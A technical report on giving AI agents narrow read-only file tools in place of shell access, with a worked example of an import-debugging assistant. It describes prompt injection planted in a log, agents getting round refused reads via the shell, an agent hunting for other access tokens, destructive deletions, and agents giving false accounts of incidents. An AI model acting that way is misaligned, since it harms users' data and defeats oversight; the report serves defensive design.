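# Read-only file tools instead of shell access for AI agents: allowed directories, output limits and timeouts

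## How agents use tools, and what a shell adds

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The tools may search the web, query a database or open a file. Many agents also have a shell, a text interface for running programs by typing commands, which lets them do nearly everything their user could do on the same computer. Many tasks do not need that much access. An agent that only has to look at files can instead use a few read-only tools, which can list, search and read files but not change them. These tools work only in named directories and have fixed limits on output and running time.

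Suppose a company's server imports a batch of customer data every night. Last night's import failed, and an engineer asks an AI agent running on the server to find out why. The agent needs to read the import's logs in `/srv/app/logs` and its settings in `/srv/app/config`. The server also holds secrets the agent doesn't need: a file of passwords and keys at `/srv/app/config/.env`, and a directory of confidential logs at `/srv/app/logs-private`. Both are awkward to exclude, because the password file is inside a directory the agent has to read, and the confidential directory's name begins with the full name of a permitted one.

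### From request to result

The model itself runs nothing. It takes in text and puts out text, and a program around it, the harness, does the rest. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract: the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model produces a structured request when it needs one of them. That request is a tool call. It consists of a tool's name and its arguments, and in the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out it also carries an identifier, so that the harness can match the result to the request later. The assistant's first call might look like this, with `start` as the first line to return and `count` as the number of lines:

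```
{"name": "read_file",
 "arguments": {"path": "/srv/app/logs/import.log", "start": 1, "count": 200}}
```

The harness receives the call and decides whether to run it, sometimes by asking the user. If it runs the call, it opens the file and puts the two hundred lines into a new message. It then sends the model this result, along with the tool definitions, the engineer's question and the model's earlier call. The model may respond with another call, perhaps for a settings file named in the log, and the harness repeats the process. The loop ends when the model answers the engineer without making another call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents misuse file access, reports that a session can run to hundreds of these rounds.

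Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how tool output fills the context window in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the model processes a prompt, software converts it into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, typically a word or a piece of one. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one pass, including both input and output. Since the conversation so far is sent to the model again on every round, each line a tool has returned keeps taking up room until the harness shortens the history. Bolin points out that an agent could use up the window by making hundreds of calls in a single turn. One careless read of a large enough log file would also use it up.

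Some tools come from outside the harness through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). A call to an MCP server has the same two parts, the tool's name and its arguments. In the sample request published with the July 2026 version, the tool's name is `search` (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

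### The same read through a shell

An assistant with a shell could get its two hundred lines this way:

```
{"name": "shell",
 "arguments": {"command": "head -n 200 /srv/app/logs/import.log"}}
```

With the shell tool, the harness again receives a name and some arguments, and the model gets the same lines back, but other calls to the same tool could do far more than read a file. `read_file` only opens one file and returns some of its lines. No path or line numbers will make it delete anything, because its code contains no deletion. The shell tool passes whatever text the model supplies to a command interpreter. Replacing `head -n 200` with `rm` would delete the log, and a slightly longer command could read the password file and post it to a web address. The tool can do anything that the programs its account can run are able to do, including programs that the model writes on the spot.

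A shell tool's definition can give little detail about what the tool will do. Bolin prints the definition for Codex's shell, which has fields for a command, a working directory and a time limit, and requires only the command. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces another harness's description of its shell tool, where the entry for side effects begins "anything the command does" and then lists file creation, network calls and package installs. The description also recommends a separate `read_file` tool for reading files.

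The account's rights still limit what a shell can do. If the account can't write to `/srv/app/logs`, `rm` fails there. A sandbox (a barrier that the operating system or a virtual machine puts around a program) can narrow those rights further. But agents on a user's machine normally run with that user's privileges, as Zhong and colleagues note, and an engineer who maintains an import can usually delete its logs.

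A structured call gives the harness a place to add a check, but the structure alone does not make the call safe. A `delete_file` call would be structured too, and a `read_file` tool that accepted any path would return the password file as well as the log. Zhong and colleagues observe that a harness implements its own file tools and can therefore check each call against a rule about paths. The harness does not implement the programs that a shell starts, so the rule never applies to them.

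Developers have good reasons to give agents a shell. It replaces dozens of specialized tools that they would otherwise have to write. The research harness in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) includes fifteen tool implementations, but a model typically uses two of them, one for editing and one for bash, a common shell. Frontier models are also trained to use bash, and in the office-work tests in *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a bare shell outscored both interfaces without one. Developers who remove the shell should expect somewhat worse results on open-ended work, though finding out why an import failed is much less open-ended.

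### Honest errors and planted instructions

A tool call can do harm that nobody intended. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant why an import stopped, and the log shows that the disk was full. An assistant with a shell may then delete old logs to free space, though the engineer asked only for an explanation. Actions that did not match the user's intent were the most common failure of the model itself in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

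Bad calls can also come from prompt injection, in which the model follows text in something it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The nightly import takes in data from outside the company, and when it rejects a record, it may well copy the record into the log so that the engineer can see what was wrong. Suppose a customer has typed into the address field of such a record that any AI reading this should look up the server's passwords and send them to a certain web page. The assistant would then see that instruction when it read the log, even if the customer had no account on the server.

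The assistant may obey because the log lines and the engineer's question arrive in the same stream of tokens. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why it is hard to train models to ignore instructions outside the user's own messages. Agents are useful partly because they take up new instructions as they go, for instance when they learn to use a tool from its documentation. Such instructions differ from an attack in their source and in how far they change the task, but an agent can't reliably establish the source. Some developers train models to rank instructions by source, with tool results at the bottom. Christodorescu and colleagues call these methods best-effort heuristics, and cite attacks that get past them. They add that even a model that never obeyed a planted instruction could still be influenced, since it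 has to base its next call on what it has read. A false line in the log about where the settings are would be enough to send the assistant to the wrong file.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, defines excessive agency as a weakness that permits damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Its entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, lists model error and prompt injection as common triggers. Excessive agency ranked sixth in the 2025 list. It ranks third in the 2026 edition, and prompt injection remains first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

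The harness receives the same command to delete the logs whether the model misjudged its task or a stranger planted the instruction. The designer of a tool therefore does better to set motive aside and consider the worst that a well-formed call can do, where "well-formed" means only that the call names an existing tool and supplies arguments of the right type. With a shell, such a call can do anything the account can do. With a `read_file` tool that doesn't check paths, it can disclose any file the account can read, which is still bad but much more limited. A better model helps by making the worst call less often, but the call does the same damage when it happens.

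### Least privilege, and why agents seldom have it

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described a way to limit the worst case in advance. It called this the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason it gave was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. The paper also described a protected subsystem, a collection of programs and data in which outside programs can reach the data only by calling specified entry points. A read-only file tool is a modest example of a protected subsystem.

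The principle is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because nobody knows in advance what the job will be. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, and often no developer to write such a list, only a user with a request in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose permission to write. But by then it has read text from strangers, and that text may influence any model that has to work out the new permissions.

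*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that developers give agents broad sets of tools and credentials at the outset because the value of agents lies in flexible execution. It argues for setting least privilege at several levels, including which tools the model can see, which arguments it may pass to them and how much data they return.

The evidence suggests that agents can't be relied on to choose the weaker tool themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents over 544 scenarios, in which 6 of them picked a more powerful tool than the task required in more than 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models did this more often after a temporary failure, when agents look for another way to complete the task.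 A tool description that recommends `read_file` is therefore a weak safeguard if a shell is also available, and limiting the worst-case damage requires removing the shell.

The import assistant is an easier case than the general-purpose agent. It answers one kind of question, and the engineer who sets it up knows which directories hold the answer before anyone asks. In effect it has a developer again, who can write the list of permissions. Both OWASP and Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommend narrow tools over open-ended ones such as a shell, and OWASP's illustration is an application that has to write some output to a file: give it a tool that writes files, because with a shell it could run any other command as well. The argument for reading is the same, and the list for the import assistant comes to four limits:

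- The tools offer only operations that list, search or read files, so that no call can change a file or start a program of the model's choosing.
- A directory allowlist names `/srv/app/logs` and `/srv/app/config` as the places where the tools may read, and the tools refuse every path outside them.
- An output cap fixes the most text that one call may return to the model.
- A client-side timeout makes the harness stop waiting for a call after a set time, whether or not the tool cooperates.

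An allowlist with those two entries still lets the assistant read `/srv/app/config/.env`, so the password file will need a rule of its own.

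## What has gone wrong when agents had a shell, and why filtering commands did not prevent it

Developers who worry about an agent's shell usually keep it and add a command filter, which is a rule that tells the harness to allow a shell command, deny it or ask the user about it, depending on the command's text. For the import assistant, the engineer might allow commands that begin with `head` or `grep`, deny those that begin with `rm`, and have the harness ask about everything else. Writing these rules takes a few minutes, less time than building separate file tools, so there would be little reason to remove the shell if filters worked well.

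### 290 reports of damaged, deleted and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub issues, where users report faults to a program's developers. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a US government catalogue of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

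The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents, where harm had definitely occurred; 49 exploits, where someone had demonstrated an attack; and 83 weaknesses, which nobody had yet shown to cause harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their categories for damage and causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed the rest. Their damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, minus any report that lacked the relevant detail, and their cause figures cover all 290 reports.

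Agents overwrote files in 44% of the damage reports, for example by replacing source code with placeholder text or emptying a file. They deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%, including keys, `.env` files and other kinds of secrets that the import server holds. In 42% of cases the harm extended outside the project the agent was working on, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%).

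Users permanently lost data in 40% of the cases (all the affected data in 23% and part of it in 17%). In another 29% they recovered everything with substantial effort, typically from backups, and in 31% they did so easily. Engineers can't count on an agent to report its own accidents. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or made-up recovery steps.

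Overwriting and deletion together account for 83% of the damage, and a read-only tool can do neither. That figure is not an estimate of how many cases read-only tools would have prevented, because most of the agents were coding agents whose users wanted them to change files. Some agents also overwrote files with their harness's own editing tools rather than a shell. The import assistant, by contrast, does not need to write anything to do its job.

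The causes overlap, so one report can appear in several rows here:

| Cause | Whose failure | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Action did not match what the user wanted | Model | 130 |
| Model did not follow an explicit instruction | Model | 56 |
| Prompt injection | Model | 21 |
| Shell loophole | Harness | 77 |
| Filter blind to a command's effect | Harness | 52 |
| Fixed policy too loose or too strict | Harness | 130 |
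| User had turned on automatic approval | User | 80 |
| Approval prompt did not show the effect | User | 31 |

Most of the wrong actions are ordinary mistakes. One agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another was allowed to delete only files it had created, but deleted all the project's code. A third tried to delete a file named `~`, which the shell also uses as an abbreviation for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory. Such errors outnumber prompt injection by six to one in the sample, though users are also less likely to notice and report prompt injection.

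Instructions did not reliably prevent these errors. In 38 reports, the model did not follow an instruction that was still in its context. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction while shortening a long conversation, a problem that improving the model would not fix.

Suppose the engineer blocks `read_file` from opening `/srv/app/config/.env` on the import server but leaves the assistant with a shell. The harness refuses the `read_file` call, so the assistant runs `cat` on the same path, and the passwords still end up in its context window. Zhong and colleagues found that agents got around refused writes and deletions the same way.

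None of this requires a hostile model. An agent trying to finish a task treats a refusal as an obstacle to work around, like a missing file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's log of internal incidents, of an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task. Without asking, it began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. An import that failed because a password had expired would put the assistant in the same situation.

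One of the study's findings counts against the design this report describes. Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 reports to fixed policies and conclude that rules written in advance suit agents badly, because nobody can predict which files a task will need. Loose rules permit misuse, and strict rules block real work until the user switches them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor did this so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A directory allowlist is also a rule written in advance, but it should work better for the import assistant, whose questions all concern the same two directories. If an engineer keeps having to widen the list, that suggests an allowlist no longer suits the task.

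The sample can't show how often these failures happen. The products involved have millions of users, and nobody has counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so 158 incidents over two years might mean a high rate or a very low one. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a mangled settings file. Leaks are probably under-represented because they can go unnoticed. In 8% of the cases where the user's awareness is known, the user never noticed the incident, and those reports come from security researchers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but these counts don't rank the products, because a popular product with a public issue tracker will collect more reports whatever its quality. The sample does establish which kinds of failure occur in practice, and that the usual guardrails have let each of them through.

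### Two deletions in 2026

Two later cases show in more detail how an agent can destroy files while trying to be careful. The press took both accounts from the users' own posts, so some details may be wrong.

The first case involved a developer whose software analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs and told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten went smoothly, and the last required a new "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

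The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows file system entry that looks like a folder but points to another directory on the same computer, and these junctions pointed back to the live project. According to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, the existing build script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to remove the old one.

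The script had a safeguard against following links, but it was incomplete. A Czech account, volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, says the script was written to avoid symbolic links, and that a Windows junction is not one. TechRadar says it protected the junctions themselves but not the directories nested below them. Either way, the script went through the junctions into the live project and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only the mirror's 7,332 files should have been deleted, and the other 48,218 were in the live project.

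The deletion also removed most of the project's local Git repository, which held earlier versions that the developer could have used to restore everything else. Git's index still listed 7,221 paths, but their contents were gone, and the developer admitted to having no proper copy elsewhere. The agent reported the damage immediately: "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." The post is no longer on Reddit.

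The second case is from August 2026. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, ran many agents that left temporary files in `/tmp`. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and empty it when the agent finished. The model proposed a check for agents that were still running. Guillemot said the result was too complicated.

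The model then began a safety review of the script without being asked. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to a different model, then to another, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 set out to test whether the script would refuse to delete places it should never touch, and used Guillemot's real home directory as one of the test cases.

According to Tom's Hardware, the script correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target, but the test's clean-up step reused the variable name from the test and deleted the directory. Dagens PS's *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, a Swedish report that quotes Guillemot's posts, differs slightly, saying that the deletion tool was supposed to refuse the attempt and didn't. Guillemot stopped the process too late. The temporary files survived, and he later reconstructed most of the lost data from Git, session logs and other records.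 Tom's Hardware suspects that the switch to a weaker model contributed, which is plausible but only a guess.

In the same month, Tom's Hardware reported a similar case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it (*Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*).

In the first two cases, the agent wrote the deletion code itself. The command that started the junction script was probably little more than `python` and a file name, so a rule against `rm` would not have matched it. In Guillemot's case, the target was stored in a variable, so a rule against deleting the home directory could easily have missed it too.

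Neither user could have switched to read-only tools, because both wanted files changed. But an agent with a shell can write such a script no matter what the user asked for. An import assistant that decided on its own to free disk space might well write a script to do it, and that script would have only the safeguards the assistant put in it.

### Why a command's text doesn't settle what it does

A filter checks the text of a command, but the damage depends on what the command does when it runs, so a filter can allow harmful commands and block harmless ones.

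First, many commands can have the same effect. To prevent deletion, a filter would have to block `rm`, but also `unlink`, the deletion function in Python's standard library and the equivalent in every other language on the machine. Zhong and colleagues list several of these and call the rest countless. An agent may also bypass the filter without trying to, for example by deleting a file from a Python script it is already writing.

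Second, the same command can have different effects at different times. The command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever `setup.py` contains when it is called. Suppose the file is harmless on Monday, but on Tuesday someone adds a line that empties a directory. The command's text hasn't changed, so a rule that checks only the text must either allow the command on both days or block it on both days, and it will be wrong on one of them. Adding more rules that check only the text doesn't help.

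The engineer could respond by blocking Python and allowing only programs that read, but identifying those programs is harder than it sounds. Suppose the assistant needs to list the log files that changed last night. The obvious program is `find`, which searches directories by name, size, time of last change and other criteria. Most people would readily put it on a list of safe commands.

Its Linux manual page, *find(1)*, also documents an action that deletes every file the search matches, and others that run a program of the caller's choice on each match. The manual warns that `find` evaluates its command line as an expression, so putting the delete action before the search conditions makes it try to delete everything below the starting directory. A model that got the order wrong could empty `/srv/app/logs` with a command that the filter had approved as a search. The manual also warns of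 "unavoidable security problems" with one form of the action that runs programs, and recommends another form.

An engineer who knows all this can write a narrower rule that permits `find` without those actions. The engineer must then do the same for every other program on the list, and again whenever a new version adds an option. Shells also allow several commands on one line, or one command inside another, so the rule has to identify every command before it can check any of them. Zhong and colleagues also note that attackers have used commands on approved lists to write files and run their own code.

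The companies behind the harnesses have put real work into this. Zhong and colleagues compared the filters in six of them:

| Harness | Default rules | Size of the code | Patterns users can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 150 | not public | wildcards |
| Codex CLI | 120 | 4,700 lines | prefixes |
| OpenCode | 10 | 800 lines | wildcards |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | 1,500 lines | regular expressions |
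| Cursor | none | none | wildcards, only to allow |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | 5,600 lines | regular expressions, but no rule to ask |

The number of rules ranges from none to about 150, which suggests that nobody knows how many would be enough. Claude Code sets aside permission rules that would let a command run arbitrary code, and Anthropic concedes about its own list of these rules that "any list will inevitably be incomplete."

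The failure of command filtering would matter less if the model could tell when an ordinary-looking command was about to do damage. Zhong and colleagues tested this while evaluating YoloFS, their file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They set up eleven small projects, each with 10 to 41 lines of code, in which a routine command, such as running a code checker or clearing out old build files, also destroyed something it should not have touched. In three projects the destructive code was hidden in a compiled program, but in three others it could be seen by opening a single short script.

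Without YoloFS, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each let the damage happen in ten of the eleven projects. Google's Gemini let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user every time, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command, and its question showed the command but not what it would delete. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well read more carefully. But the scripts were short enough to check in a few seconds, and the agents mostly ran the command without checking them first.

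### Asking the user

Filters pass doubtful commands to a person. With the import assistant, the engineer would have to read each unusual command and approve or reject it while also dealing with a failed import.

The engineer again sees the text of the command. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a multi-line script with its own error handling, and offered to stop asking about the editing program used in the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than the other designs do. Few people other than experts can understand such a line.

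The agent may supply an explanation for a command, but *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the model writes it, so a dangerous command can come with a reassuring explanation. The paper recommends that the harness show its own warning first, in a separate row.

The number of prompts makes things worse, because a long session can produce hundreds, nearly all for harmless commands, and people stop reading them. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts according to an earlier Anthropic post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures prove little on their own, since a careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which shows they can say no to something they have read.

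Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who understood it to be a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

These numbers may somewhat overstate how often people approve dangerous commands, because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative to manual approval. But even if people guarding their own files caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still let more than half through.

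In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer permission requests. The practitioners were comfortable with limited, low-risk access and much less so with sensitive data or destructive actions, but they said that time pressure and trust affect how closely they look. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only be fatigue. They cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

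When a tired user approves a command, harnesses tend to make the approval permanent. According to Anthropic's documentation, answering a shell prompt in Claude Code with "don't ask again" permanently allows that command in that project, whereas the same answer for a file edit lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic also reports that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to allow shell commands. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent.

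A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic's documentation reserves that mode for isolated environments where Claude Code can't cause damage, and it seems unlikely that so many sessions ran in one. Given how often users switch prompts off, the 80 reports of automatic approval that Zhong and colleagues collected are unsurprising.

Asking for approval less often can reduce fatigue, but it also lets some attacks through without a prompt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated agents that make payments, assuming that each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next. When the harness asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and actions that no longer triggered a prompt accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The exact figures depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, but at any rate of fatigue,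 dropping prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions. To choose those prompts, the harness has to identify which commands are dangerous, which is the same problem that command filters face.

### What filters are still good for

Some practitioners would reply that this holds filters to the wrong standard. *Stop asking me*, a post from March 2026, argues for allowing every shell command in Claude Code except three, each of which would delete the whole disk or the home directory. Its reason is that everything else is recoverable, open to review in Git or confined to a development environment. Such a filter does not interrupt daily work, and it would stop a model that typed one of those three commands outright.

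Lecture slides from UT Austin express the same view more carefully, describing rules that deny commands by their text as "guardrails against accidents, not security against a determined subprocess." That seems right, though such rules catch only the accidents someone has thought of. The developer with the junctions was also using Git, but the script deleted the repository.

Allow rules have worked better than deny rules at reducing the number of permission prompts. An engineer who receives five prompts a day will read them more attentively than one who receives two hundred. When Anthropic built its automatic mode, it kept users' narrow allow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, and suspended the broad ones.

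Anthropic's automatic mode is also a filter, but it uses a second model to assess each command's likely effect and whether it fits the user's request, so it should catch a deletion hidden inside a harmless-looking wrapper. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. An earlier version missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

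A filter that stops most dangerous commands is well worth using whenever an agent has a shell, and a coding agent needs a shell to run tests and install packages. The import assistant does neither, so an engineer who gave it a shell would be accepting the risk of dangerous commands the filter misses in return for commands it doesn't need for its job. Claude Code already treats reading as a separate case. According to Anthropic's documentation, its tools for reading and searching files run without an approval prompt.

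## Designing the read-only tools

A developer who gives an agent a shell never has to decide what the agent will need to look up. Building read-only tools starts with that decision. For the import assistant, the engineer can write down the questions they would try to answer themselves after a failed import:

- Which log files exist, and which of them changed last night?
- How large is the import's log, and when did the import last write to it?
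- What do the lines just before the failure contain?
- Where else does the same error or customer number appear?
- Which settings file contains the database address in the error message?

Five operations are enough to answer all of them:

| Tool | Parameters besides `path` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `list_directory` | none | names and types of the entries in one directory |
| `file_info` | none | type, size and time of last change |
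| `read_file` | `start`: whole number, at least 1; `count`: whole number, 1 to 500 | numbered lines |
| `find_files` | `name`: pattern such as `import*.log`, 1 to 200 characters; `changed_since`: optional date and time | paths of matching files |
| `search_text` | `text`: 1 to 200 characters; `ignore_case`: true or false; `max_results`: whole number, 1 to 100 | matching lines with file name and line number |

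Every tool also takes a `path`, a string of at most 1,000 characters that begins with `/`. The upper limits on lines and results are starting values, since the right limits depend on how much text the model can use effectively.

A designer who wants fewer tools could drop `file_info` and have `list_directory` return sizes and times. Replacing `list_directory` with `find_files` and the pattern `*` works less well, because a search for files never shows empty directories. An empty directory where the import expected a data file might fully explain the problem.

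The list has no tool for following a log as it grows, because last night's import has already stopped. It also has no tool for reading compressed files, which may be a mistake. Many servers compress old logs, so the assistant couldn't compare last night's run with a successful one from last week. If the engineer needs that comparison, `read_file` can decompress the files with a standard library.

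### One tool in full

This is the complete definition of `search_text` that the harness sends to the model:

```
{
  "name": "search_text",
  "description": "Find lines containing an exact piece of text in the
    import's logs (/srv/app/logs) or settings (/srv/app/config).
    Searches one file, or a directory and everything below it.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
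      "path": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^/",
               "maxLength": 1000},
      "text": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 200},
      "ignore_case": {"type": "boolean", "default": false},
      "max_results": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1,
                      "maximum": 100, "default": 50}
    },
    "required": ["path", "text"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
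}
```

(The description is wrapped only to fit the page.) The `input_schema` part uses JSON Schema, a standard notation for the permitted shape of structured data. The schema helps the model write a valid call but doesn't guarantee one, so the harness has to check each call against it before doing anything else. The last line makes the harness reject any parameter the schema doesn't list.

The definition has no parameter for extra options. Such a parameter would save developers from adding new ones later, but it would let the model use every option of the underlying search program.

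`search_text` looks for exact text, whereas many search tools accept regular expressions, a pattern language in which characters such as brackets and dots have special meanings. Log lines often contain those characters. An assistant that copies `rows[0] missing` out of a log and searches for it as a regular expression will look for `rows0 missing` and find nothing. With exact text, the assistant occasionally needs an extra call, for instance to find lines with either `ERROR` or `FATAL`.

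### Three ways to build it

The harness can do the work with its own file functions. In Python, for example, it would read the file line by line and keep the lines that contain the model's search text. No other program starts, so nothing can misread that text as a command or an option. *ai_shell*, a page on Python's public package index, PyPI, documents a library built this way. The library reimplements commands such as `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and `find` in Python, confines them to one root folder and generates the schemas. It also includes tools that edit files, so a developer has to name the permitted tools for each session.

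A harness that uses its own functions also has to handle details that established programs already handle. The library treats every file as UTF-8, the most common text encoding today. An import that takes data from other companies will eventually log a name in an older encoding, and the tool then needs a rule for bytes it can't decode.

The harness can instead start one fixed program, without a shell, and pass it a list of separate arguments. For searching, a good choice is ripgrep, a fast search program whose command is `rg`:

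```
subprocess.run(
    ["/usr/bin/rg", "--no-config", "--no-ignore", "--text",
     "--line-number", "--with-filename", "--fixed-strings",
     "--", text, path],
    stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL, env={}, capture_output=True)
```

The model supplies only `text` and `path`. The harness's author wrote everything else, including several options that override ripgrep defaults suited to searching source code. According to Debian's *RG(1)* manual page, ripgrep skips files excluded by a project's `.gitignore`, and it stops searching a file when it meets a zero byte, which it treats as a sign of binary data. Projects often have Git ignore their logs, and a crash can leave zero bytes in a log. With the defaults, the assistant might search `/srv/app/logs` for the error and get no matches even though the error is there.

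Ripgrep also skips hidden files such as `.env` by default. That doesn't protect the password file, because ripgrep will search a hidden file if the call gives its path.

The riskiest way to build the tool is to join the pieces into a command line and give it to a shell:

```
subprocess.run(f"rg --fixed-strings {text} {path}", shell=True)
```

If `search_text` inserts `text` unquoted into a shell command, a semicolon in `text` ends the search and begins a second command, even though the model sees a tool with typed parameters. An ordinary search for `customer's record` also fails, because the shell treats the apostrophe as an opening quotation mark. Developers can use functions that quote text for a shell, but they have to use them correctly everywhere. Passing the arguments as a list, without a shell, makes these functions unnecessary.

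*Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, an October 2025 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, ranks general approaches to preventing remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. It considers wrappers, which give each command its own handler that checks the input, significantly better than lists of safe commands but less safe than sandboxing. Wrappers are better than lists partly because all input passes through one place where a developer can examine it. For wrappers, the post recommends never starting the command through a shell and always putting the separator `--` before the model's text.

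That ranking covers tools that run commands. File functions inside the harness don't run commands, so they avoid this kind of attack, though they can still open the wrong file. For the import assistant, the simplest sound choice is to write four of the tools as file functions and use ripgrep for `search_text` only if the logs are large enough for speed to matter.

### Keeping the model's text out of the options

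A program started without a shell receives its arguments as a list of strings. By convention, strings that begin with a dash are options, which change what the program does, and other strings are data, such as file names. The list doesn't record which strings came from the developer and which came from the model.

MITRE's *CWE-88*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls the resulting flaw argument injection. Its example is a script that runs `ls -l` on a file name after checking that the name contains only letters, digits, underscores and dashes. The check blocks every character with a special meaning to a shell, but `-aR` passes, and `ls` then lists the whole directory and everything below it.

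The import assistant could trigger this by accident. If the log contains the line `-1 rows imported`, the assistant may well search for it. Without a separator, ripgrep would reject the search because it has no option called `-1`. A planted instruction could do more harm, because one of ripgrep's documented options runs another program on each file it searches.

The separator `--` marks the end of the options, so a program treats everything after it as data, even if it starts with a dash. Under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, every utility except `echo` and `test` should support this, according to Bash Hackers Wiki's *End of Options*. MITRE also suggests using internal functions instead of a command, or refusing values that start with a dash. Refusal suits file names better than search text, since it would block the search for `-1 rows imported`. The `path` parameter already excludes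 a leading dash because its value must begin with `/`.

A separator keeps the model's text from being read as options, but ripgrep also reads options from a configuration file if an environment variable names one, so the example starts it with an empty environment and `--no-config`. The model never writes an option itself, even a harmless one. When it sets `ignore_case` to true, the harness adds `--ignore-case`.

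Some programs use the `--` separator differently. Suppose the engineer wants the assistant to see what changed yesterday in `/srv/app/config`, which is tracked in Git. In some Git commands, `--` separates versions from file paths, so a version name has to come before it, where Git can read the name as an option. King (2019), in *[PATCH 0/3] --end-of-options marker*, described this problem and proposed a separate marker, `--end-of-options`, which Git's manual now recommends for these commands. Blocking dangerous options by name would be a poor substitute, since many Git commands also accept shortened forms of their options.

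NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025) describes this mistake in mcp-server-git, an MCP server that gives agents access to Git. Its `git_diff` function, which shows the differences between versions, passed its arguments to Git without checking them. A value that looked like an option could make Git overwrite any file the server could write to with its output. The fix rejects values that begin with a dash and checks that any other value names an existing version.

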